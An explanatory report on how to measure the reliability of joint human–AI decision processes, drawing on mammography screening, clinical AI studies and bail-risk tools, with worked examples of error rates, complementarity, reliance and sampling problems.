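# Reliability of human–AI decision processes over time and across conditions of use

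## What is a human–AI decision process, and what does it mean to call it reliable?

A human–AI decision process is a repeatable procedure in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one decision. Researchers have closely followed one used in breast cancer screening in Germany. A radiologist reads a woman's mammograms in a viewer that also runs an AI model. If she finds something suspicious, she reports it. If she marks the images as unsuspicious but the model has rated them highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and she has to look again and accept or reject the suggestion.

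*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines this procedure at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of its authors work for Vara, the company that makes the software. At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. The alert appeared in 2,233 of these examinations, radiologists accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Those 204 diagnoses are best credited to the combined procedure, including the rule that the alert appears only after the radiologist has given her own assessment, because the model cannot call a woman back for further tests and the radiologists had just judged the same images normal.

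In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) therefore treat the whole procedure as what can be reliable or unreliable. Most of the vocabulary that follows is theirs, slightly simplified.

### The process and its single runs

A process serves a task, which consists of a kind of input, a set of possible answers, and a loss, which is a number for how bad each wrong answer is. In screening, the input is four X-ray images and the answer is "suspicious" or "unsuspicious". To set the loss, whoever assesses the process has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. The German programme found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women in the study, so a rule that cleared everybody would be wrong only about six times in a thousand (somewhat more, counting the cancers that nobody found). Under a loss that counts all mistakes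 alike, that rule would score very well even though it would never find a tumour.

The protocol is the set of rules for how the person consults the AI, handles disagreement and reaches the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Twenty used a sequential protocol, in which participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Four, some of which tried both, used a concurrent protocol, which showed the advice from the start. The German viewer mixes the two. Its alert comes after the reading, but the software also tags examinations that the model rates as clearly harmless as "normal", and this tag appears in the worklist before the reading. Median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged examination and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert. Tagged examinations are presumably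 easier, so we can't tell from the times alone whether the tag made anyone read faster.

More protocols are possible with more than two parties, partly because the parties can act in more orders. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treats "expert, then assistant, then AI" and "expert, then AI, then assistant" as different protocols, although the same three take part.

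A single decision is one run of the process on one case, such as one radiologist giving one answer about one set of images. Ferrario and his co-authors let the cases change from run to run, and even the people, as long as they are qualified, but the task, the protocol and the AI stay fixed. Under a strict reading, a software update therefore starts a new process with no track record. But they also write of one process whose reliability an update can weaken. This looser usage is more practical, but it makes it easy to forget that the earlier reliability figures were measured with the old software.

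Whether a process is judged reliable also depends on where it is taken to end. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The 1,077 accepted alerts led to only 541 recalls. The process that ends with a radiologist's mark is therefore part of a longer one that ends with the recall decision, and assessments of the two may have different results.

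The conditions of use are the circumstances under which the process runs: the cases, users, sites, workload, protocol and AI version. In the German study they were women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms, 119 radiologists, mammography machines from five vendors, and a rule that let radiologists choose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. A hospital that made the viewer compulsory would be running the process under slightly different conditions.

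### Three error rates

To find out how well a process does, an assessor needs a labelled record: a dataset of past cases with the inputs, the decisions, and the outcomes that someone established later. For n cases, with true outcomes y and answers ŷ, the average loss is

L = (1/n) × [ℓ(y₁, ŷ₁) + ℓ(y₂, ŷ₂) + … + ℓ(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

where ℓ is the loss on one case. If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, L is simply the share of wrong answers. Putting in the person's unassisted answers gives the human-alone error, putting in the AI's answers gives the AI-alone error, and putting in the final answers gives the joint error. All three must come from the same cases, or the comparison means little.

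A process shows complementarity on a record when its joint error is lower than both the human's error alone and the AI's error alone, and the margin is called the gain. Bansal and colleagues made complementarity the goal in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). To give it a fair chance, they chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They tested whether people did better when the AI explained its suggestions. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, which left little net improvement.

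Later results are mixed as well. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven clinical studies in which clinicians diagnosed first, then saw the AI's answer, then decided. Turned from accuracies into error rates, their figures are these:

| Task | Human-alone error | AI-alone error | Joint error | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
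| Knee lesions (MRI) | 24% | 20% | 23% | no |
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 41% | 30% | 34% | no |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 21% | 22% | 12% | yes |
| Bleeding potential (colonoscopy) | 27% | 17% | 22% | no |
| Small-bowel lesions (capsule endoscopy) | 22% | 19% | 20% | no |
| Ulcerative colitis activity (endoscopy) | 17% | 20% | 16% | yes |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 23% | 27% | 20% | yes |

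In all seven studies, the pair did better than the unassisted clinician, but in four it did worse than the AI alone. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and none of the seven followed a process in routine use, so the table is better evidence that these results can occur than of how often they do. However, Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) that found the same pattern. Pairs often did better than the person alone, but on average they did not do better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

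### Choosing an answer and producing a new one

In the simplest kind of process, the final answer is always either the person's or the AI's. Researchers call it self-reliance when the person's answer stands and AI reliance when the AI's does. Reliance is easily confused with reliability and with trust. Raees and Papangelis use "trust" for an attitude towards a system and "reliance" for observable behaviour. Someone can distrust a system and still follow it, and neither trust nor reliance shows that the answers are good.

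Other processes can end in an answer that neither party gave. If a doctor expects a patient to stay six days and the software predicts ten, they may settle on eight. If they favor different diagnoses, the doctor may decide on a third. On a yes-or-no question, a new answer can arise only when the two parties agree and the person then decides against both, because when they disagree the final answer has to match one of them. In the spinal X-ray study, 26 of 288 final answers went against a shared first answer; 10 of these corrected a mistake and 16 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In the colorectal study, 245 such reversals were right and 173 were wrong. The counts do not show why the clinicians changed their minds, but one possibility is that they looked at the images again.

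This report uses the ordinary definition of complementarity, which averages performance across cases before comparing the pair with the person and the AI alone. Under this definition, a process that only ever picks between the person's answer and the AI's can achieve complementarity. Suppose there are two cases, one that only the person gets right and one that only the AI gets right. Each alone is wrong half the time, but a person who knew whom to follow on each case would make no mistakes. Ferrario proves that a process limited to picking cannot achieve complementarity, but he uses a stricter benchmark, which takes the better of the two answers on each case and then averages. A process that picks from the same two answers can at best tie with that benchmark.

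The hard part is knowing whether to follow the person or the AI when they disagree. Assuming that an answer they agree on always stands, Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity occurs if and only if two conditions hold. When the person's answer is chosen in a disagreement, it must be right more often than wrong, and the same must be true when the AI's answer is chosen. The knee study met the second condition but not the first. Radiologists overruled the AI in 440 cases and were right in 202 of them, so they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting its answer more often. In the 67 disagreements where they did accept it, the AI was right 46 times.

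### Why beating both parties is not the same as being reliable

Complementarity is not sufficient for reliability. Two poor parties can achieve it, as Ferrario and colleagues put it, "by being less bad together than each is on their own". Suppose that the person errs on 48% of cases and the AI on 45%. If the two together err on 40%, they show complementarity but are still wrong too often to be reliable.

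Complementarity is not necessary for reliability either. If the AI makes no mistakes on a task, complementarity is impossible because no joint error can be lower than zero. Yet a protocol under which the person copies the AI's answer would be as reliable as a process can be. The same is true if a flawless person ignores the AI. A looser definition, which requires only that the pair do no worse than the better party, would remove this problem. Ferrario and his co-authors mention that option but keep the strict version.

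A decision process can be highly reliable with hardly any complementarity even when the AI is not flawless. The same paper describes a forensic laboratory where a certified examiner uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Within the tool's validated conditions, both are accurate and they usually agree, so together they do only slightly better than the better of the two would alone. The laboratory puts its effort into peer review, proficiency tests, version control and refusing recordings outside the validated range. It does not pursue the small gain from complementarity, because every extra round of checking takes the examiner's time and has to stand up in court.

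In the clinical studies in the table, clinicians and AI together erred on about 20% of cases in each of the small-bowel and colorectal groups. Only the colorectal pair counts as complementary, because its AI was weaker. Knowing whether a pair is complementary therefore doesn't help a patient judge how often its final answer is wrong.

Complementarity is still useful evidence that removing either party would have produced more errors on the recorded cases. That is a good reason to keep both, at least where the gain is large enough to justify the extra work and holds across groups of patients as well as on average.

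### What the word "reliable" covers

Here, a process is reliable when it tends to give adequate decisions across stated conditions of use. The idea comes from reliabilism, a family of philosophical theories that tie a belief's justification to the process that produced it. What counts as adequate depends on the field. Accuracy is usually the main criterion, but for high-stakes work Ferrario and colleagues also include the proper handling of uncertainty and an acceptable balance between kinds of error.

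Reliability of this kind is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. It concerns what the process usually does over many runs, and it comes in degrees. A reliable process still gets a case wrong sometimes. Because an unreliable process often gets a case right, one correct diagnosis is very little evidence that the process is reliable.

Psychologists and social scientists use "reliability" in a different sense. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, define it as the extent to which a measurement, test or model gives repeatable, consistent and stable output when different people use it on different occasions. They use "validity" for the separate question of whether it measures the right thing. They give the example of models used in courts to predict reoffending, which developers often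 train on re-arrest records. Arrest rates differ between racial groups even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict arrests well but crime badly. Such a model might still be perfectly consistent, as is the rule that clears every woman in a screening programme.

The two senses overlap. If two runs of a process give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question about the same patient, one of them is wrong, so a very inconsistent process cannot be right most of the time. Consistency limits how often a process can be right, but a process can be right much less often than that limit allows.

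The accuracy of the AI alone is another separate quantity, and the one developers most often report. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms. The software caught 54.1% of the cancers and the reader 43.7%, but the software cleared slightly fewer of the healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). These results don't show how well radiologists would do with the software's output in front of them. It would be risky to guess, since in the knee study the pair did not do as well as the better AI did alone.

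The gap can run the other way too. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a mathematics student who uses a free chatbot that makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tests edge cases and checks the results against his textbook. The chatbot alone deserves little confidence, but the student and chatbot together deserve somewhat more, because his way of working catches many of its errors. (The authors still rate the pair's reliability as low, since nobody has validated the chatbot for the task.)

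### Why the evidence always comes afterwards

All three error rates depend on the true outcome, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. The radiologist, for example, does not yet know whether the woman has cancer. An assessor can therefore establish complementarity, or a low joint error, only for past cases whose outcomes are known. To apply that result to a new case, the assessor has to argue that it resembles the past ones.

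"Later" can mean years. A biopsy settles a suspicious finding fairly soon, but a cancer that everyone missed may be found only when symptoms appear or at the next screening round. The evaluation of Google's system used 39 months of follow-up. A joint error based on outcomes that take this long to arrive describes the process as it was several years earlier.

An AI's accuracy can be calculated from its answers and the truth, but testing for complementarity also requires a record of the person's own answer, the final answer, and enough about the protocol to reconstruct how the person's answer led to the final one. The German alert allows the radiologist's own answer to be recorded, because it appears only after she has made her first judgement. In a concurrent protocol she never makes an unassisted judgement, so the human-alone error must come from another source, such as other radiologists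 who read without the AI.

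## How is joint performance estimated from records of past cases?

In a labelled record, the outcome is often easier to obtain than the interaction between the person and the AI, though it can take a long time to arrive. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an organisation can frequently get outcomes from routine follow-up or periodic audits. To record the interaction, the software has to store each answer when the person or the AI gives it, including answers that the person later revises.

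### What the record must hold

| What to record | What the assessor needs it for |
|---|---|
| The person's first judgement | The human-alone error, and whether the AI changed anything |
| The AI output as the person saw it | The AI-alone error, and what advice the person had |
| The final decision | The joint error |
| The outcome established later | All three error rates |
| The user | Differences between people, and an honest margin of error |
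| The site and date | The conditions of use, and changes over time |
| The protocol and software version | Which process produced the decision |

What the person saw can differ from what the AI calculated. The German screening viewer shows no alert to a radiologist who has already marked the images as suspicious, so the model's ratings alone would not show which radiologists had seen an alert.

The assessor also needs a rule that turns the AI's output into an answer. The German software places some examinations between "normal" and "highly suspicious", so the AI-alone error and the gain both depend on where the assessor sets the cutoff. An assessor who sets it after seeing the results could make the AI look weaker, and the pair more useful, than they are.

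When a protocol has several steps, the record needs an answer from each. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 21 medical professionals classified heart rhythms. They answered, saw a diagnosis that they took to be the AI's, answered again, saw a written explanation, and then gave a final answer. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not quite relevant. The second answer is needed to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the explanation.

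### Why a log of the AI's accuracy is not enough

The same AI accuracy can lead to very different joint results. Suppose that a doctor and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 20 wrong. If they err on the same 20, they never disagree, and 20 errors remain whichever answer the doctor follows. If they err on different questions, they disagree 40 times, and a doctor who always knew whom to follow would make no mistakes. A log of only the AI's answers and the outcomes would give an AI accuracy of 80% in both cases.

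There is some evidence that joint performance depends on how much the cases people get right overlap with those the AI gets right. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) compares two AI deployments that differed in joint performance. The users might have treated the two systems differently, or the systems might have been right on different cases. To separate these explanations, the analysis sorted cases into four groups according to whether the human and the AI were each right, then calculated how often people ended with the correct answer in each group across both deployments. It used these pooled rates with each deployment's own mix of cases to estimate how the deployments would have performed if their users had behaved the same way. The difference in mix accounted for most of the difference in performance. To measure the mix, an assessor needs both the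 person's answer and the AI's for every case.

### The gain and its cost

Written as a formula, the gain is

G = min(human-alone error, AI-alone error) − joint error

G, calculated from the error rates in the previous section's table, was 9 percentage points in the spinal X-ray study and −3 points in the knee study.

A positive gain may still cost more than it is worth. Ferrario and his co-authors therefore define a net gain:

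net gain = G − λ × c

Here c is the amount of resources the interaction uses, for instance minutes of staff time, and λ is the reduction in error that an institution demands for each unit of those resources. Suppose a process lowers the error by 2 points and takes an extra minute per case. The net gain is 1 point for a hospital that demands 1 point per minute, but −1 for a hospital that demands 3, so the second hospital should stop using the process by its own standard.

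An institution cannot get λ from a dataset, because λ depends on how much the institution values staff time. Ferrario and colleagues suggest three ways to set it. The institution can adopt a policy rule, such as allowing an extra minute of expert review only if it reduces the error by a stated amount. It can borrow from an existing standard, such as the thresholds health economists use to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. Or it can consult experts, affected people and oversight bodies, and document its reasons. Whichever method it uses, a claim that a process is worth the staff time means little unless λ is reported with it.

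Ferrario et al. add up the cost over the whole record, while G is an average per case. If λ stays the same, a record twice as long has twice the cost but the same gain, so it is safer to state the cost per case, like G. The extra cost also depends on which alternative the joint process is compared with. If the AI alone does better than the clinician alone, the alternative is the AI, which takes none of the clinician's time, so all the time she spends reading the case counts as a cost of keeping her involved.

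### Where the human-alone error comes from

Once an organisation uses an AI system for every case, its new records no longer show how often people err without it. The assessor can usually get the AI-alone error by running the software on stored cases, but has to get the human-alone error from another source.

An assessor can estimate unassisted performance from records made before the AI was introduced. These records cost little to obtain, and the people in them really were unassisted. But other things may have changed since then. If a hospital has since bought better scanners or begun to see healthier patients, its error rate would have fallen anyway, and an assessor who compares the two periods would wrongly credit the AI with that improvement. The two periods also contain different cases, so the assessor cannot check whether the AI helped on any particular one.

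Another option is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's output. This gives an unassisted and an assisted answer from the same person on the same case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that people may anchor on their first answer, which makes them less willing to accept good advice. They add that many real workflows do not include an independent first judgement. A hospital that introduces one to measure the process has changed the protocol. People who know that advice is coming might also put less effort into their first answer, which would make the human-alone error look too high.

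The second answer also comes from a second look at the case. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays first without software and then with it. After a one-month break, they repeated the exercise with a differently tuned version. The unaided reading always came first, and the analysis did not correct for reading order or repeated exposure, so any improvement could come partly from looking twice. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a mammography study from 2003, had the same weakness. It describes the bias as probably small, because the reading was fast and remembering an image does not necessarily make a reader more accurate. This reasoning addresses memory, but a second look can reveal something new even to a reader who remembers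 nothing. An assessor could measure this effect by asking some readers to reconsider their answers without any advice.

The mammography study raises another concern, which is that readers who know they are being tested tend to flag more images, so they catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. The human-alone error measured in any such test may not match readers' everyday performance.

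A third option is to withhold the AI's output at random, so that the cases with and without it should be alike on average. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how an assessor can then compare the human alone, the human with AI, and the AI alone. They applied the method to a judge's decisions on whether to impose cash bail, some of which were made with an algorithm's risk assessment, and found that the assessment did not make the decisions more accurate.

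Random withholding is the strongest of the three designs, but if the AI does help, some people go without that help, which a hospital may find hard to defend. The people who decide without the AI on those cases have also used it on others, which may have changed how they decide. In the bail study, some outcomes were also visible only for defendants whom the judge released. Letting staff choose when to use the AI, as the German programme did, is not an adequate substitute. If radiologists use it for difficult images, for example, the assisted cases may have more errors even if the software helps.

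Evaluators can also obtain the missing comparison afterwards by having people redo some past cases without the AI. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) considers how to obtain missing comparisons on a fixed budget. It studies AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and can be expensive to run again, so both the human-alone and the AI-alone results may be missing. Its method chooses which tasks to measure, and which of the two results to measure on each, to learn as much as possible about whether the human and AI together outperform both. The paper also reports on six clinical settings in which clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone, so a hospital that had only the human-alone comparison would have counted all six as successes.

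### Agreement with the AI does not show decision quality

Schoeffer and colleagues show that an organisation cannot replace a measurement of accuracy by monitoring how often its staff follow the AI, which it might do because outcomes can take years to arrive. In their example, an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows it on seven. If she follows it exactly when it is right, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones, only four are correct. At these rates, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Following 70% of recommendations at random would give an average accuracy of 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

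How often a person agrees with an AI limits how accurate their final decisions can be. To be more accurate than an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person has to follow it in more than 80% of cases. The AI is wrong in only 10% of cases, so someone who overrides it in 20% can at best correct those errors and introduce as many new ones.

The same improvement in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. In another of their hypothetical examples, people follow a 70% accurate AI half the time, cannot tell good advice from bad, and are right in 50% of cases. One kind of explanation makes them follow the AI 30% of the time, another makes them follow it 90% of the time, and both raise accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only correct recommendations, but too few of them. With the second, every override is a mistake. A designer who looked only at accuracy would think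 the two explanations equally good and would not know how to improve either.

For yes-or-no tasks, an assessor can work out how many overrides were right and how many were wrong from three numbers: the AI's accuracy, the final accuracy and the rate of agreement. The assessor doesn't need to know what people answered before they saw the AI's answer. This method is enough to compare the pair with the AI alone, which is the only comparison Schoeffer and his co-authors require for complementarity. It doesn't give the error rate of people working alone, and it cannot show whether someone who agreed with the AI would have given the same answer without it.

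### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

People may do worse with an AI than they could because they follow it too often or too rarely, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. They define reliance as the probability that the final answer is the AI's when the person's own first answer was different. They exclude cases where the two agree because the final answer doesn't show whom the person followed. Measuring reliance this way therefore requires a record of the person's first answer.

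One method compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses the better answer as often as that information allows. A second score is the best the ideal decision-maker could do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The difference between the first and second scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the second score and the real person's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is better from cases where the person is.

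In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases where a doctor and an AI disagree, the AI is right in 60 and the doctor in 40. The doctor follows the AI in 70 cases and is correct in 45 of them. She keeps her own answer in the other 30 and is correct in 15. She therefore gets 60 cases right, the same number as if she had always followthe AI. With perfect choices she would get all 100 right, or 90 if she still had to follow the AI 70 times, since the AI is right in only 60 cases. Of her 40 errors, 10 therefore come from following the AI too often and 30 from following it in the wrong cases.

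No real doctor could know who is right every time, so this calculation overstates what she could achieve. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious version, in which the ideal decision-maker sees only broad groups of similar cases and makes the best choice for each group. They report that it supports the same conclusions.

One experiment they reanalyse, by Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations brought little net benefit. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants answering law-school admission questions did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, and explanations would be more useful if they showed where the AI tends to fail.

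In another experiment, which asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI. The experiment left almost no room for complementarity because the AI was so much better that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgements.

### How much the AI changed people's minds

*Under what influence* uses the same three answers to measure how far an AI changes decisions. On a yes-or-no question, the first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In two of them, the clinician is wrong at first and the AI is right; she switches to the AI's answer in one and keeps her own in the other. The counts of the eight patterns are enough to calculate all three error rates.

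Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though their figures for each study add up to 314 clinicians. The clinicians answered online questionnaires about past cases, mostly with a simulated AI, and gave their own judgement first. Six of the seven rows in the previous section's table appear to come from these experiments.

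| Measure | Endoscopy | Spinal X-ray | Heart rhythm | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Decisions that clinicians changed | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The self-anchoring figure compares the odds that clinicians keep a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds that they switch to the correct one. The automation bias figure compares the odds that wrong advice misleads them with the odds that they rightly ignore it. For both, a value well above 1 indicates a problem. The influence index is how much clinicians' agreement with the AI increases from their first judgement to their final decision, corrected for chance agreement.

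Agreement was almost the same in the X-ray and knee studies, yet the clinicians in the X-ray study changed their answers four times as often. Most of the agreement in the knee study existed before the radiologists saw any advice. Their high self-anchoring figure fits the previous section's finding that they overruled the AI too readily. The paper also interprets the 0.30 for heart rhythm as a sign of over-reliance, but by its own rule a value below 1 is not evidence of automation bias.

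The influence index for the knee study is zero overall but between 0.03 and 0.18 in every subgroup, and it is hard to see how both can be right. The paper also estimates that radiologists need to make 19 decisions with the AI to avoid one mistake, using a formula that converts a standardised effect into a number of cases. The benefit calculated from the paper's own counts is much smaller. Radiologists changed 6% of their answers, and the changes for the better exceeded the changes for the worse by 18% of all changes, which works out to about one fewer mistake in every 90 decisions.

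The paper's measure of "appropriate influence" is also negative in three of the four studies, which would mean that clinicians used the advice less sensibly than chance would predict. However, when the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the measure counts the case as appropriate only if her confidence rises. The chance baseline also assumes that confidence always changes. A clinician who is right, hears that the AI agrees and stays just as sure therefore lowers the score, so the negative values may be weak evidence about the quality of clinicians' decisions.

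### How much can 2,000 cases show?

Suppose an assessor has a complete record of 2,000 cases, 100 from each of 20 users. The error rate is 14% for humans alone, 12% for the AI alone and 10% for the two together, so the joint process gains 2 percentage points over the AI alone. If all the cases were independent, the standard error of the joint error rate would be √(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000), or 0.67 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 8.7% to 11.3%.

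But the cases are not independent, because some users are better than others. If the record happens to include several weak users, each of them contributes 100 cases with too many errors. Statisticians describe this similarity with a within-user correlation, ρ. When each user contributes m cases, the effective sample size is

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 2,000 / 5.95, or about 336 cases. The interval for the joint error runs from 6.8% to 13.2%, more than twice as wide as before. This correlation means that the users' underlying error rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points. With only 20 users, the interval should be slightly wider still, from 6.6% to 13.4%. Users at the same site may also resemble one another, which would reduce the effective sample further.

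Recording more cases from the same people adds little to the effective sample size. Another 100 cases from each of the 20 users would raise it only from 336 to 365, and it could not exceed 400 however many cases were added. Collecting the same total of 2,000 cases from 40 users, with 50 cases each, would raise it to 580.

Accounting for how cases are grouped can overturn a finding. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that assigned whole classrooms to practise with or without AI help. Students who had practised with one of the AI systems seemed to do worse in an exam taken without it a few minutes later. When the reanalysis accounted for the grouping of students into classrooms and corrected for small samples, the data no longer supported that conclusion.

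It also casts doubt on the subgroup results in *Under what influence*. In the knee study, the paper reports 73% agreement for specialists who saw the AI's advice without an explanation, with an interval from 73% to 74%. Twelve radiologists each read 60 scans in that condition, so there were at most 720 decisions. Even if all 720 came from specialists and were independent, the interval would extend about 3 points either way. Campagner and his co-authors use such intervals to decide which subgroups differ and what kind of AI suits each, so those recommendations are less certain than they look.

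The standard error of the gain has to be calculated separately. In the example, the interval for the joint error includes the AI's 12%, but this doesn't settle whether the gain is real, because the AI and the pair faced the same 2,000 cases. An unusually hard set of cases would raise both errors and largely cancel out in the difference. The standard error of the gain therefore depends on how often one was right and the other wrong. Suppose the final decision was right and the AI wrong in 100 cases, and the reverse happened in 60. The difference is 40 cases, or 2 percentage points. If the cases were independent, its standard error would be √(100 + 60 − 40²/2,000) / 2,000, or 0.63 points, and the interval would run from 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the two error rates had come from separate sets of 2,000 cases, the interval would run from 0.1 to 3.9 points.

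This still ignores differences between users, some of whom may improve on the AI's decisions while others make them worse. The simplest remedy is to calculate the gain separately for each user and treat the 20 results as the data. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the standard error is 5 / √20, or 1.1 points, and the interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3. The assessor could not then rule out that the AI alone would have done just as well. To claim complementarity, the assessor must also show by the same test that the joint error is lower than the human-alone error, which is 4 points higher in this example. If the human-alone error comes from an earlier period or from cases where the AI's output was randomly withheld, the assessor cannot pair assisted and unassisted results for the same cases, and will usually need more cases to detect the same difference.

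## What if the decision determines which outcomes are seen?

The calculations so far need a correct outcome for every case in the record. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have come to court, and a doctor who treats a patient early may never learn whether she would have fallen ill without treatment. Other records contain only a proxy for the outcome that matters, or the outcome is not yet known. Each of these problems can bias the estimate of the joint error, and a larger record of the same kind has the same bias.

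### Outcomes that one decision hides

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are visible only for cases decided in a certain way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives bail and life support as examples. A judge who detains a defendant cannot find out whether the defendant would have missed a court date, and doctors who withdraw life support from a comatose patient cannot find out whether the patient would have recovered.

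Suppose judges who use a risk score decide 1,000 cases. They release 700 defendants, of whom 105 fail to appear, and detain 300. An assessor who looks only at the released defendants will report an error rate of 15%. But detaining someone who would have come to court is also a mistake, and nobody knows how often the judges made it. The joint error rate across all 1,000 cases is 30.5% if 200 of the 300 detained defendants would have come to court, and 15.5% if only 50 would have.

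The observed failure rate can improve while the decisions get worse. If the judges detain another 100 people, of whom 20 would have failed to appear, the failure rate among released defendants drops from 15% to 14.2%, but the judges have corrected 20 mistakes and made 80 new ones. A court that introduced a harsh risk score and then monitored only missed court dates could easily conclude that the score was working.

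### Outcomes that the decision changes

A correct alarm can look false because somebody acted on it. Suppose a hospital uses an alarm for dangerous infections on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would develop one without early treatment. The alarm goes off for 80 of those 100 and for 40 patients who would have stayed well. Doctors treat all 120 and prevent 60 infections. Only 20 of the treated patients then fall ill, so an assessor who compares alarms with infections will count 100 false alarms instead of 40. The alarm also missed 20 infections, so the apparent error rate is 12%, while the true rate is 6%. If the treatment had worked every time, the apparent error rate would have been 14%.

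Some interventions change outcomes enough to distort measures of a model's accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. If a university sends an adviser to students who a model predicts will drop out, some of them will graduate because of that help. Anyone who checks the predictions against graduation will count these students as the model's mistakes.

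A decision can also make the predicted event more likely. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) give the example of a lender who expects a business to go bankrupt and refuses it a loan, which raises the chance of bankruptcy. The prediction may then come true only because the lender acted on it. They call a prediction's effect on its own outcome "outcome performativity". Decisions that tend to prevent the predicted event make the joint error look higher than it is, while decisions that tend to cause the event make the error look lower.

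To score the hospital's decisions properly, the assessor would need to know what would have happened to each patient without early treatment. The assessor can see this only for patients who did not receive it, so for treated patients that outcome is missing, much as in the bail example. The gap is harder to notice here because the record still shows an outcome for every patient.

### Outcomes that stand in for something else

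People often care about something that no dataset contains, such as how much medical care a person needs. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this target from the proxy that developers and assessors use in its place. For medical need, the proxy may be the cost of a patient's care. Cost depends on how much care people receive as well as how ill they are, so a sick person who rarely sees a doctor can look healthy. The paper cites earlier work in which a poor choice of proxy produced racial disparities in access to health resources.

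A proxy can make the AI look better than the pair when the AI is worse. Suppose the proxy gives 100 of 1,000 patients the wrong label. The AI has learned from labels of the same kind, so it repeats the label's mistake for 60 of these patients, and it errs on another 60 whose labels are correct. Its true error is 12%. A nurse who uses the AI and also talks to the patients errs on 10 of the mislabelled patients and 90 of the others, so the pair's true error is 10%. But an assessor who trusts the labels counts every right answer about a mislabelled patient as wrong. Measured against the labels, the AI errs on 10% of cases and the pair on 18%.

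Label errors unrelated to either party's answers would make the comparison less clear but would not reverse it. A reversal can occur when the AI is trained on the same proxy that the assessor later uses to judge it. The decision can also affect the proxy differently from the target. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the cost of care while improving the patient's health.

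### Outcomes that have not arrived

Bad outcomes are often known sooner than good ones. Suppose that police rearrest 200 of 1,000 released defendants within a year, at a steady pace, so that 50 have been rearrested after three months. If the assessor counts everyone else as not rearrested, the error rate among the released appears to be 5% instead of 20%. If the assessor leaves out everyone else whose year is not over, only the 50 rearrested defendants remain and every release looks like a mistake.

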